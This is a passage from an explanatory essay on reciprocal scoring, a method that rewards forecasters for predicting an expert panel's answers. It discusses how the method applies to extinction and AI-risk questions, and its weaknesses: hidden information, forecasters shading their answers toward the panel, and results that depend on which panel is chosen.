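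This is good evidence that predicting an expert panel's forecasts can motivate people about as well as predicting reality. It is weaker evidence for forecasts of extinction, because the questions settled in under four weeks and the superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on the true outcomes. A panel could not compete for such prizes on a question that no one can settle.

A second study came closer to that situation. Two teams of a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. Their forecasts converged. In a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, Karger and colleagues say the resulting recommendations hold up in hindsight.

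The policy questions show another advantage over markets. A market that compared the risk of an AI catastrophe with and without a moratorium might show a higher risk with one even if it helped, because governments may be most willing to adopt a moratorium when the danger is greatest. Karger and colleagues avoid this problem by asking forecasters to suppose that a policy takes effect at once and everything else stays the same.

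#### Why agreement isn't truth

An employee who learns of a secret breakthrough can profit by trading on it in a market, but under reciprocal scoring should ignore it unless the other group is likely to find out too. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams for this reason. If each of 50 people on the other side has a 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. If each has a 1% chance, as might be true of a well-kept company secret, the chance that all 50 miss it is about 61%.

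Forecasters may also adjust for what they see as other people's mistakes. In the model that Karger and colleagues use, forecasters care about both the truth and the prize, and report a weighted average of their own estimate and the answer they expect from others. Suppose Ruth puts the risk of extinction at 30%, expects others to say 10%, and cares three times as much about the prize as about the truth. She reports 15%. This problem disappears under the model's assumption that her best guess about the world is also her best guess about what others will say. Karger and colleagues argue that choosing forecasters with strong records makes it reasonable to expect unbiased answers from the others. But those records come from elections, economies and epidemics, and Ruth may think that the same people are wrong about AI.

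The choice of panel can therefore determine the result. Suppose the median estimate is 10% among AI researchers and 1% among general forecasters. The organizer will get an answer near 10% by rewarding people for matching the researchers, and near 1% by rewarding them for matching the forecasters. Participants could agree closely in either case. Two groups that have read the same reports can also make the same error and still receive full prizes.

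*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) proposes reciprocal scoring to supplement ordinary accuracy scores. It also proposes testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgments of which questions are most informative, which explanations are most insightful and which measures would reduce the risk most. An organizer could also ask each forecaster for two numbers, their own probability of extinction and their prediction of the other group's median. Ruth could then answer 30% and 10%, and readers would see that she disagrees with the group, which a single report of 15% would not show. Only the 10% could earn her a prize, so readers would have to take the 30% on trust.
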